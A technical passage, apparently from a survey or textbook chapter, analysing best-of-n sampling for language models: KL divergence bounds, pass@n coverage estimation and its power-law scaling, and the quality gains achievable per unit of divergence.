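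For the coin with four samples, ε is 0.5 whichever side comes up. The estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. With sixteen samples, the estimate and the true value agree to three decimal places.

A single estimate can be misleading when the returned output is common in some runs and rare in others. In the five-output example with a hundred samples, most runs return the second-best output and give an estimate near 1.4 nats, but about one run in a hundred returns the rare best output and gives an estimate close to the formula's 3.6. Averaging the estimates over repeated runs addresses this. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, so there is little downside to using it when the model's probabilities are available.

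The expression is a proven upper bound if ε is the probability of the truly highest-scoring output, but in practice nobody knows which output that is. The researchers conjecture that the average of the practical version is also an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support this conjecture, but it remains unproven.

### Ties, continuous outputs and other measures

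The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that every output has a different score and that the number of possible outputs is finite. Mroueh (2024) removes both assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Applying the same processing step to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, because the step adds no information about which distribution a sample came from.

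Here the two starting distributions are those of a single random point on the line and of the rightmost of n such points. The divergence between them is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Both policies use the same processing to turn a point into a score and then the score into an output, so the divergence between their outputs cannot be larger. (Mroueh uses random waiting times instead of points on a line, but a change of variable turns one integral into the other.) The bound also holds when outputs tie, provided that best-of-n and the base policy choose among equally scored outputs in the same proportions, and it holds for continuous outputs, such as those of some image generators.

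The argument also shows that the old equation holds only when the processing loses no information. This requires each score to identify a single output and the scores to have a continuous distribution, which is never quite true of a text generator.

The data-processing inequality holds for many measures of difference between distributions, so Mroueh uses the same density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, to bound each of them. The table lists the bounds and their values for three sample sizes.

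| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, best-of-n policy first | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 |
| KL divergence, base policy first | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 31.3 | 499 |
| Total variation (at most 1) | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger (at most 2) | 2(1 − √n)²/(n + 1) | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
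| Rényi divergence of order 2 | ln(n²/(2n − 1)) | 0.83 | 3.47 | 6.22 |

The divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy grows logarithmically with n only under some measures. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any one set of outputs, is already close to its maximum at 64 samples. The difference is largest for the top 6.4% of the base policy's outputs, from which best-of-64 draws its answers 98.5% of the time. A KL divergence of 3.17 nats is therefore compatible with a nearly complete change in what users see.

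The chi-squared measure is the likelihood ratio averaged over the outputs that best-of-n returns, minus one. It grows roughly as n/2. Rényi divergences have an adjustable order. At order 1 they equal KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the largest likelihood ratios. As the order goes to infinity, the bound becomes ln n, because no likelihood ratio can exceed n.

Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL divergence makes the biggest difference. With the base policy first, the bound is n − 1 − ln n, which grows almost linearly with n. This version averages over the base policy's outputs, so it measures how strongly selection suppresses them. With 64 samples, a median output keeps less than a trillionth of its original probability, so one typical base-policy output is enough to tell that best-of-64 did not produce it. Best-of-64 returns an output from the bottom half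 only if all 64 draws fall there, which has a probability of about 5 in 10²⁰.

The divergence with the base policy first also grows in the coin example, so its growth is not an artefact of the smooth calculation. Each extra sample halves the chance that the bad answer is selected, which adds about 0.35 nats to this divergence and brings it to 21.5 nats at 64 samples. The ordinary divergence levels off at 0.69 nats. Whether a large value is a concern therefore depends on what selection is suppressing.

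### Why the bound holds for any scorer

The derivation doesn't depend on what the scores mean. The scores determine the order of the outputs along the line, and the calculation is the same for every order. Beirami and colleagues ran their Gemma tests with two scorers that had little to do with quality. One gave higher scores to outputs that were more probable under the model, and the other gave higher scores to shorter outputs. The bound held for both, as the derivation implies.

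The bound also holds for any other rule that returns one of n independent draws from the base policy, such as a majority vote or a person's arbitrary choice. If a set of outputs has probability q under the base policy, a rule can return a member of the set only if at least one draw lands in it, so the probability of returning one is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If outputs are ranked on a continuous scale without ties, best-of-n reaches this maximum for every top slice of the ranking. For example, it returns an output from the top 10% whenever it has drawn one. No other rule can concentrate probability more than this, and more concentration means more divergence, so no rule's KL divergence from the base policy can exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n.

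One such rule is soft best-of-n, described in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It chooses among the n samples at random, with weights that favour higher scores, and a parameter β sets the strength of that preference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a separate bound for this rule, ln(n/(1 + (n − 1) × e^(−βR))), where R is the maximum score. If β × R is 1, the bound for 64 samples is 0.97 nats, well under the general limit of 3.17. As β increases, this bound rises towards ln 64, or 4.16 nats, and the general limit becomes the tighter of the two.

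The argument does not apply to a system that merges several drafts or rewrites the winner, because the text it returns may not be one of the draws. The guarantee also covers only one selection per answer. If a system selects repeatedly while writing an answer, the divergences can add up.

The bound holds for any scorer, so it carries no information about the quality of the selected answers. In the coin example, if the two scores are swapped so that the bad answer scores higher, best-of-3 returns the bad answer, rather than the good one, 87.5% of the time, but the KL divergence is still 0.32 nats. The reward gained per nat depends on how the scores are distributed, and whether a higher score is useful depends on the scorer.

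Even a meaningless ranking can produce the full divergence. Suppose a scorer assigns every possible essay a fixed random number, and best-of-64 returns the essay with the highest number. If exact duplicates are rare, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the base policy is almost exactly 3.17 nats, the same as with a perfect judge, but its essays are no better on average.

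## Coverage: how success grows with n when answers can be checked

With an exact checker, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of its n samples is correct. How often that happens depends only on the base policy and n. Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample; many papers write it as pass@k, with k as the number of samples. A one-line formula gives coverage for a single problem. Averaged over a set of problems, coverage usually grows much more slowly than the formula suggests, because the hardest problems need far more samples than the rest.

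### One problem, many attempts

Suppose the base policy solves a problem with probability p. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, ten samples give a 40% chance of success and 50 samples give 92%. If p is 0.1%, it takes 1,000 samples to reach 63%. As a rule of thumb, 1/p samples give about a 63% chance and 3/p samples give about 95%, which also holds for the earlier one-in-10,000 example.

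While n is well below 1/p, each extra sample adds almost the full p, so coverage grows nearly in proportion to n. Once n passes 1/p, most additional correct samples are for a problem that an earlier sample has already solved. At p = 5%, the first sample adds 5 percentage points and the fiftieth adds 0.4.

This is also the ceiling derived in the previous section, so no other scorer can do better than an exact checker.

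For a set of problems, coverage is the average of the formula over the problems, each with its own p. The average success rate of a single sample isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose a single sample from a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in one set. In a second set, it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average success rate of a single sample is 5% on both sets, but 50 samples per problem cover about 92% of the first set and just under 50% of the second.

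### Estimating coverage from a batch of samples

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from samples. The obvious method is to draw n samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one success. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no.

Another method is to draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and put c/N into the formula in place of p, but this underestimates coverage on average. For a problem with p = 5%, true coverage at n = 10 is 40%, while estimates from ten samples average 28%. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

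The standard estimator avoids this error. For N samples with c correct, and any n up to N, it is

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of all possible n-sample batches that contain no correct sample. Each of those batches is a fair draw of n independent samples, so the average over all of them has no systematic error, and it is less noisy than the result from a single batch. With ten samples, one of them correct, the estimate for n = 5 is 50%, because half of all five-sample batches include the correct one. Putting c/N into the formula would give 41%.

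When no sample is correct, the estimator gives zero for every n, even though the true p may be small but above zero. After 10,000 failures, a p of up to about 3 in 10,000 is still plausible.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used this estimator to measure coverage on five tasks.

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct | Samples per problem |
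|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 128 | Final answer matches the answer key | 10,000 |
| MATH: harder mathematics | 128 | Final answer matches the answer key | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH: formal theorems | 130 | A proof checker accepts the proof | 10,000 |
| CodeContests: programming contests | 140 | Program passes all the tests | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite: real software issues | 300 | Edited code passes the project's tests | 250 |

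On the first four tasks, the researchers sampled from two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On the software issues, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, with tools for searching and editing code, and each sample was a whole session of work on an issue. Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the three models on every task they tried, but with enough attempts all three exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

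DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison favours repeated sampling, because the same tests both select the successful attempt and grade it. A developer with a new bug report rarely has tests that can already identify the right fix.

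Even so, a few cheap attempts could solve more issues than one expensive attempt. With the same tools for every model, five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Whether a smaller model has higher coverage for the same amount of computation depends on the task. The smaller Llama model did better than the larger one on both mathematics sets and on the formal theorems, but the larger model was almost always better on the programming contests.

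Brown and colleagues also tested weaker models on MATH and CodeContests. On CodeContests, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. That means it solved ten of the 140 problems, while all 10,000 samples failed on each of the other 130. If all 140 had been equally hard for the model, a single-sample success rate of 0.02% would have led to coverage of about 86% with 10,000 samples.

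Coverage depends heavily on the base policy, as results from Pythia, a family of older open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, show. On MATH, the 160-million-parameter model's coverage rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems, even with 10,000 samples. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code than Llama's and Gemma's.

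For proofs and programs, a checker can pick out the correct samples. The two sets of word problems have no such checker, so coverage there shows only what a perfect selector could achieve. The researchers compared it with three practical selectors: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the smaller Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Out of 128 problems, the extra samples therefore included correct answers to about 20 more, but that selector got only about one more right.

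All three selectors levelled off at around 100 samples. Further samples mostly add rare correct answers, which majority voting cannot pick. A reward model could in principle pick one, but only by scoring it above all the thousands of wrong answers.

### Exponential for each problem, a power law for the set

Plotted against the number of samples, most of the coverage curves had a similar shape. Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe it by

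−ln(coverage) ≈ a × n^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Once coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so the unsolved share falls as a power of n. The fit is approximate. For Pythia-160M on MATH, the published constants (a = 6.591, b = 0.280) give 61% at 10,000 samples, where the measured value was 57%. At one sample they give 0.14%, half the measured 0.27%. The smaller Llama model's curve on the formal theorems did not follow the pattern closely at all.

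Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that a power law is surprising because the chance of failure on any one problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. With p = 5%, doubling the samples from 50 to 100 cuts the chance of failure from 7.7% to 0.6%, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0035%. Under a power law with b = 0.37, the value for the largest Pythia model, each doubling removes only 23% of what is left. The researchers plotted the Pythia results separately for each of the 128 MATH problems and found the expected exponential curves, with the power law appearing only in the average across problems.

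Their explanation is that the problems differ in p, and that enough of them have a very small p. The simplest case is a set in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after n samples is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Ten samples leave 9% of the problems unsolved, 100 leave 1%, and 1,000 leave 0.1%. This is a power law with b = 1, although the chance of failing any individual problem falls exponentially. If every problem instead had p = 50%, the same average, ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved.

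The difference arises because early samples solve the easy problems, leaving ones that are harder on average. In the evenly spread set, the problems still unsolved after n samples have an average p of 1/(n + 2). After ten samples, the next one therefore solves about one in 12 of the remaining problems, but after a hundred it solves only about one in 102. If all the problems were equally hard, each new sample would solve the same fraction of those remaining.

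Real problem sets are less favourable than the evenly spread one. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. If b is below 1, problems pile up close to zero. For large n only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)ⁿ is nearly e^(−np). Substituting u = np gives

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−np) dp = C × n^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) × e^(−u) du

The last integral runs from zero to infinity and does not contain n, so it is a constant, the gamma function Γ(b). The unsolved share is therefore C × Γ(b) × n^(−b). The evenly spread set has C = 1 and b = 1. For the Pythia models on MATH, the fitted b rises with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest listed to 0.370 for the largest. At b = 0.37, taking ten times as many samples still leaves 43% of the previously unsolved problems unsolved.

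Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows a power law. The proof assumes that no group of problems has a p of exactly zero.

The explanation implies that the power law should fail when a set has no nearly impossible problems. If no problem has a p below 1%, for example, the unsolved share can't exceed 0.99ⁿ and eventually falls exponentially. The researchers found such a case in a second dataset, on repeated attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. One model answered every request within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no group of nearly impossible cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

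*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) independently arrived at much the same account. It describes the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and derives a power law from it. The exponent fitted to the results of Brown and colleagues is typically about 0.35, inside the range found for MATH. Levi also adds a factor for the highest coverage a model can ever reach, because coverage levels off below 100% when the set includes problems the model will never solve.

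Levi also shows that the curves fit well at large n if attempts are assumed to be correlated, so that later ones count for less. For instance, if the i-th attempt counts as 1/√i of an independent one, 10,000 attempts are worth about 200 independent ones. The average curve can't distinguish this explanation from one in which attempts are independent and problems differ in difficulty. The curves for individual problems support independence, because the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with n. The sampling procedure also draws each attempt independently.

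The power law therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might produce it because their designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat pattern. If a user's problems are all roughly equally hard for the model, the curve should be closer to the exponential.

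### Predicting the gain in advance

If coverage depends on the distribution of p, a developer can estimate that distribution from a modest number of samples and calculate the rest of the coverage curve. But many problems will have no successes in a small trial. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to the success counts, including the share of problems with a count of zero, and use it to estimate how small p is likely to be for those problems. In tests on artificial data, where the true exponent was known, this method's relative error was about a tenth that of fitting a line to the coverage curve. It needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. On real data from the Pythia models, the two methods gave similar exponents when all the samples were used.

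Coverage does not tell a developer what a practical selector will gain, as the MATH results show. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, a paper for a 2027 conference, try to predict that gain before running the reward model. They define it as the accuracy of best-of-n minus the accuracy of a single sample. Their 56 test cases combine models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with different kinds of further training, on mathematics or programming. For each case, they draw 64 answers to each of 200 problems at three temperatures, and feed four statistics into a linear regression:

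- how much the share of samples giving the most common answer varies from problem to problem
- how widely a typical problem's samples spread over different answers, measured by entropy, which is zero if all the samples agree
- how much the answers vary in length
- how early the first correct sample typically appears

Only the last one requires an answer key. On cases held out from the fitting, the predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Single-sample accuracy predicted the gains poorly, with a correlation of −0.24. This result is consistent with the earlier example of two problem sets with equal single-sample rates and very different coverage.

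The average entropy of the answers may account for most of the predictive power. On a subset of 50 cases, it reached a correlation of 0.889 by itself, compared with 0.890 for all four statistics together. This is plausible because selection can't improve the result when every sample gives the same answer.

The regression saves time on scoring, which took about 30 minutes per case, compared with 6 to 12 minutes to generate the answers on a graphics processor. It needs about 19 fully scored cases to learn from, so it makes up for that work once it has spared the developer from scoring about 19 more.

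The method has only a narrow record of success so far. An earlier version with 18 statistics, trained without any programming cases, ranked those cases in roughly the reverse of the true order (correlation −0.56). It judged whether two programs agreed by comparing function names and argument lists, but programs that match on both can behave quite differently. It also failed to predict gains from majority voting (correlation zero). Zhang and Li recommend the predictor for choosing which models to evaluate in full, and a developer moving to a new kind of task would need to refit and retest it.

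### What coverage overstates

High coverage may not mean that the model can solve the problems if the answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing covers 94% of the questions in ten samples. Mathematics problems often have a small whole number as the answer, and a model that hits the right number by luck once in 1,000 samples will almost certainly hit it within 10,000. A model that guesses like this does not outdo its demonstrators in any of the three senses set out earlier, whatever its coverage. Guessing is much less of a problem with formal proofs, because the checker examines every step.

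Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 solutions from the smaller Llama model that had reached the right answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. Solutions to rarely solved problems were nearly as good as the rest: of 15 solutions to problems that the model got right less than 10% of the time, 11 were sound and one was flawed. This is good evidence for that model on school mathematics, but weak evidence about how Pythia-160M, a model one-fiftieth the size, covered 57% of the harder MATH set.

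The other three of those 15 solutions were for a problem whose answer key is wrong. A man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next, and then loses one and a half times what he won. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the key gives $3. The smaller Llama model answered $3 at least three times, so the problem counted as solved. The larger model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem in the test that it was counted as failing. The error therefore gave the weaker model the higher coverage.

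Weak unit tests cause a similar problem for programs. The formula for correct answers also applies to wrong answers that pass, so the chance of a false success grows with n too. If one sample in 100 is a faulty program that passes the tests, 250 samples will include at least one such program 92% of the time. A later section covers how this affects the answer a user receives.

On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 issues had tests whose verdicts on the same code varied between runs. Some fixes passed on only some runs, for example because they didn't sort the items of an unordered collection. For these issues, the researchers ran the tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. Excluding the issues gave a similar curve, so unstable tests do not explain the rise to 56%. That check would not catch tests that accept the same wrong fix every time.

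Tests can also make measured coverage too low. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known correct solutions in Python, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that broke the problem's rules. On these problems, a correct solution must also happen to produce the expected outputs, so extra samples help partly by giving the model more chances to match them.

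Finally, coverage can mislead about what lies beyond the sampling budget. As noted earlier, success counts as ability only within a realistic number of attempts, and full coverage can require far more. If the power law fitted to the Pythia models on MATH continued to hold, the 12-billion-parameter model would need about 11 million samples per problem to cover 99% of the set, and the 70-million-parameter model would need nearly 10¹⁵.

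Such extrapolation isn't possible for Pythia on CodeContests, because each model produced 1.4 million programs without one success. Each model's average p on the set is therefore probably below about 2 in a million, but we can't tell from the data whether it is one in ten million or one in 10⁵⁰. Some programs may have had a probability of exactly zero, because the researchers sampled this task with top-p at 0.95, and a program that needed one of the excluded tokens could never appear.

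## Graded rewards: what each unit of divergence buys

When answers either pass or fail, the only thing selection can improve is the chance of a pass. Essays, summaries and chat replies vary in quality by degree, so we can also ask how much better the selected output is. We assume here that the score is the true quality, and discuss the scorer's errors in the next section.

### The expected best of n

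Suppose the quality of a base policy's outputs for one prompt follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 outputs is then 1.54 standard deviations better than a single output, the best of 100 is 2.51 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better. If essays for a prompt average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, best-of-10 averages 67.7 points and best-of-1,000 averages 76.2.

The gain grows roughly as √(2 ln n). The chance that a normal output lies more than x standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so among n outputs, about n × e^(−x²/2) should lie that high. This number drops to one at x = √(2 ln n), so the best output should be about there. The estimate is too high for practical values of n because it leaves out a factor that makes high outputs even rarer. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72 standard deviations instead of 3.24. But the gain does grow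 about this slowly, and doubling the gain from 100 samples would take about two million.

The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so a base policy with more varied outputs benefits more from selection. Suppose a second model's essays average 55 points with a standard deviation of 10. Its single essays score lower on average than the first model's, but best-of-10 raises its average to 70.4 points, above the first model's 67.7. Only the spread among outputs for the same prompt counts, not differences between easy and hard prompts, because best-of-n never chooses between prompts.

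The same arithmetic gives the number of samples an imitation policy needs to overtake its best demonstrator. If that demonstrator's typical work is one standard deviation above the average demonstration, and the model reproduces the whole range of demonstrations, four samples are enough, because the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.

Other distributions give very different results. The table compares the normal case with a bounded case, where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a heavy-tailed case, where the lowest quality is 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. In the heavy-tailed case, extremely good outputs are rare but much more common than in the normal case.

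| n | Bounded: gain in standard deviations | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 155 |

The three columns are close at ten samples and far apart at a thousand, so a developer who has only tried small values of n can't tell which one applies. When quality is bounded, it soon nears its maximum and more samples add little. In the heavy-tailed case, each tenfold increase in n roughly doubles the quality of the selected output, even when n is already large.

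### A ceiling for every policy with the same divergence

Best-of-n is one way to improve quality by diverging from the base policy. To judge how efficient it is, we need to know the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence.

Let r be an output's quality, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. Choose any positive number λ and define a "tilted" policy, which multiplies each output's base probability by e^(λr) and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the average of e^(λr) over the base policy's outputs. The KL divergence of any new policy from this tilted policy can't be negative, and writing it out gives

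KL(new ‖ tilted) = KL(new ‖ base) − λ × (average r under new) + ln Z ≥ 0

Rearranging, the new policy's average quality is at most (KL + ln Z)/λ, where KL is its divergence from the base policy. For a normal distribution, ln Z equals λ²/2, so the limit is KL/λ + λ/2. This holds for every λ, and the tightest limit comes from λ = √(2 × KL):

average gain ≤ √(2 × KL) standard deviations

The tilted policy reaches this ceiling exactly. Tilting a bell curve shifts it toward higher reward by λ without changing its width, producing a divergence of λ²/2 nats.

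The KL formula for best-of-n gives its budget at each n, and the ceiling follows.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 5.06 |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the possible gain throughout. It misses the rest because it also narrows the distribution of quality, which adds divergence without raising the average. The quality of best-of-1,000 outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.35, while the tilted policy keeps the original standard deviation of 1. A tilted policy with the same average as best-of-1,000 would need only 5.25 nats of divergence.

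Mroueh proves a more general form of the ceiling. The derivation used the normal distribution only to calculate ln Z, so it still works if ln Z is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, with r now measured in ordinary points from the base average. Distributions that meet this condition are called sub-Gaussian, and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Any policy with a finite KL divergence then gains at most σ × √(2 × KL) points. The constant σ describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. A quality that always lies between −M and M meets the condition with σ = M, although the ceiling may then be far above any possible gain. In the bounded example, quality stays within 50 points of the average, so σ is 50 points, or 1.73 standard deviations. At 5.91 nats the ceiling is then 5.95 standard deviations, more than three times the largest possible gain.

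Mroueh points out that no better algorithm can exceed this limit. A higher limit requires a base policy whose quality has heavier tails. For tails that fall off exponentially, a version of the theorem adds a term proportional to the KL divergence, so the limit eventually grows linearly with divergence. Best-of-n is less efficient in this case. If quality follows an exponential distribution, best-of-1,000 gains 6.5 standard deviations, about 80% of the 8.1 that the best policy with the same divergence would gain.

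With tails as heavy as those in the table's last column, a small KL divergence puts no ceiling on the average gain. Consider a policy that copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise returns an output with a quality above one million, which the base policy produces once in 10¹⁸ samples. The new policy's divergence is only about 0.36 nats, because the enormous likelihood ratio applies to just 1% of its outputs, but its average quality is about 15,000, up from 1.5. Best-of-3 has a slightly larger divergence, 0.43 nats, but its average quality is only about 2 because it can at most triple any output's probability. A small KL divergence therefore limits the average gain only when the tails are light enough, whereas the cap on likelihood ratios limits best-of-n however heavy the tails are.

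### Win rates

Average quality means little unless answers are scored on a meaningful scale. Comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but measuring how much better it is requires a further assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model. For this reason, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prefer the win rate in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

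The win rate of best-of-n against a single base-policy output is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose we draw n + 1 outputs from the base policy, with n going to best-of-n and one serving as its opponent. Each output is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise best-of-n wins. The limit is 67% for two samples, 91% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. It applies whether the distribution of quality is bounded, normal or heavy-tailed, because a win depends only on which output is better, not by how much.

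Best-of-n reaches the limit exactly when ties are impossible. A tie lowers its win rate because it counts as half a win, and best-of-n would otherwise win most comparisons. Beirami and colleagues prove that, if different outputs never score the same, the win rate falls short of the limit by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent samples are identical. With 64 samples and a one in 10,000 chance of a match, this bound is about 0.3 percentage points.

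With short answers, the win rate can fall much further below the limit. In the earlier example, where a good and a bad answer are equally likely, half of the answers that best-of-n is compared against are good. It can at best tie with those, so its win rate never exceeds 75%. If the model already solves a problem in 90% of attempts, even perfect selection wins only 55% of comparisons. A win rate near 50% can therefore mean that the base policy had little room for improvement.

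These figures assume that the judge ranks outputs exactly as the scorer does. Human judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, well below the limit of 98.5%.

Gui and colleagues also work out the highest win rate that any policy can achieve at a given KL divergence. An output's chance of beating a random output from the base model is its quantile u, so maximising the win rate means maximising the average of u. The best policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c depends on the divergence allowed. Best-of-n multiplies them by n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, but performs almost as well. At the divergence of best-of-2, the optimal win rate is 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2 itself. This gap of 0.9 percentage points is the largest for any n, and it falls to 0.4 points at n = 4.

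The proof assumes that outputs form a continuum and that no two have the same score. Gui and colleagues consider this a mild simplification when there are very many possible responses and no single one is much more likely than the rest. Short factual answers again don't meet this condition.

### Comparison with a KL-penalised policy

When developers add the usual KL penalty to reinforcement learning, they are trying to maximise

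average score − β × KL(new ‖ base)

where β sets the price of divergence. The best possible policy is the tilted policy from the derivation above, with λ = 1/β, although in practice training only approximates it. A natural question is whether best-of-n ends up in nearly the same place.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n comes close to the optimal policy in one simplified setting. They first show that if a policy stays within the divergence budget and its average score is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most λ × ε. They then show that best-of-n reaches nearly the same score per token as the optimal policy when outputs are very long.

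Their proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The model draws every token independently from the same distribution, regardless of the text so far.
- The score is a sum of fixed values, one for each token.
- The output length m goes to infinity, and n grows as e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token.

The last assumption is hard to meet. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output requires about 22,000 samples, and a 200-token output about 485 million. Developers usually fix n in advance instead.

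The theorem also concerns the divergence between the two policies per unit of output length, so the total divergence need not disappear. For normally distributed quality, best-of-1,000 falls 0.20 standard deviations short of the optimum, where λ is 3.44, so the two policies are about 0.67 nats apart. At that distance, each output would typically double an observer's odds of telling them apart. At a million samples the policies are about 1 nat apart, so in this case more samples make them less alike, even though both remain close to the ceiling.

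Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests on cases their theorem doesn't cover. They generated random models and scores with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

A later result shows how much such tests depend on the distribution of scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, determine exactly when the two policies coincide for a single choice among outputs that never tie. The policies' likelihood ratios, n·uⁿ⁻¹ and a constant times e^(λr), agree at every u only if the score r is a constant plus a multiple of ln u. Such scores have a maximum, and the chance of falling below a given level shrinks exponentially as that level drops. In the tests by Yang and colleagues,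 each score was the logarithm of a random probability. If the underlying random numbers were uniform between 0 and 1, the scores had almost exactly this distribution, which would help explain the very small divergence.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also extend the long-output theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier text, which is much closer to how language models work. The score must still be a sum of local contributions, such as penalties for repeated words, so the theorem doesn't cover a reader's judgment of whether an argument is coherent.

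Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded scores, but it can be too loose to be useful. For evenly spread scores and two samples, it allows the policies to be almost 900 nats apart.

These results give good reason to expect best-of-n to be nearly optimal when quality has an upper limit or thin tails. With heavier tails, it can be moderately inefficient, as in the exponential example, or extremely inefficient, as in the 1/x³ example. These results compare best-of-n with an ideal policy, which training may not find. Gui and colleagues argue that best-of-n has a practical advantage because n controls the divergence without an estimate, while training can exploit errors in the estimate. On a set of chat prompts, they found that best-of-8 won most comparisons with little change in the length of answers. Trained models often changed length considerably, and the estimated KL divergence did not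 reflect this.

### Gains per sample and gains per nat

For normally distributed quality, the eleventh sample adds about 0.05 standard deviations to the expected best, and the 1,001st adds about 0.0003, less than a hundredth as much. Per nat of divergence, the gain falls only by about half, from about 0.55 to 0.29 standard deviations. One more sample adds roughly 1/n nats, so late samples add little quality mainly because they hardly move the policy.

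A method that reached the same divergence with less compute could therefore keep improving its outputs well past the point where best-of-n requires too much compute to be practical. A modest divergence can also accompany a large change in quality. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.17 nats and raises the average output by 2.34 standard deviations, to a level that only about 1% of single samples exceed.

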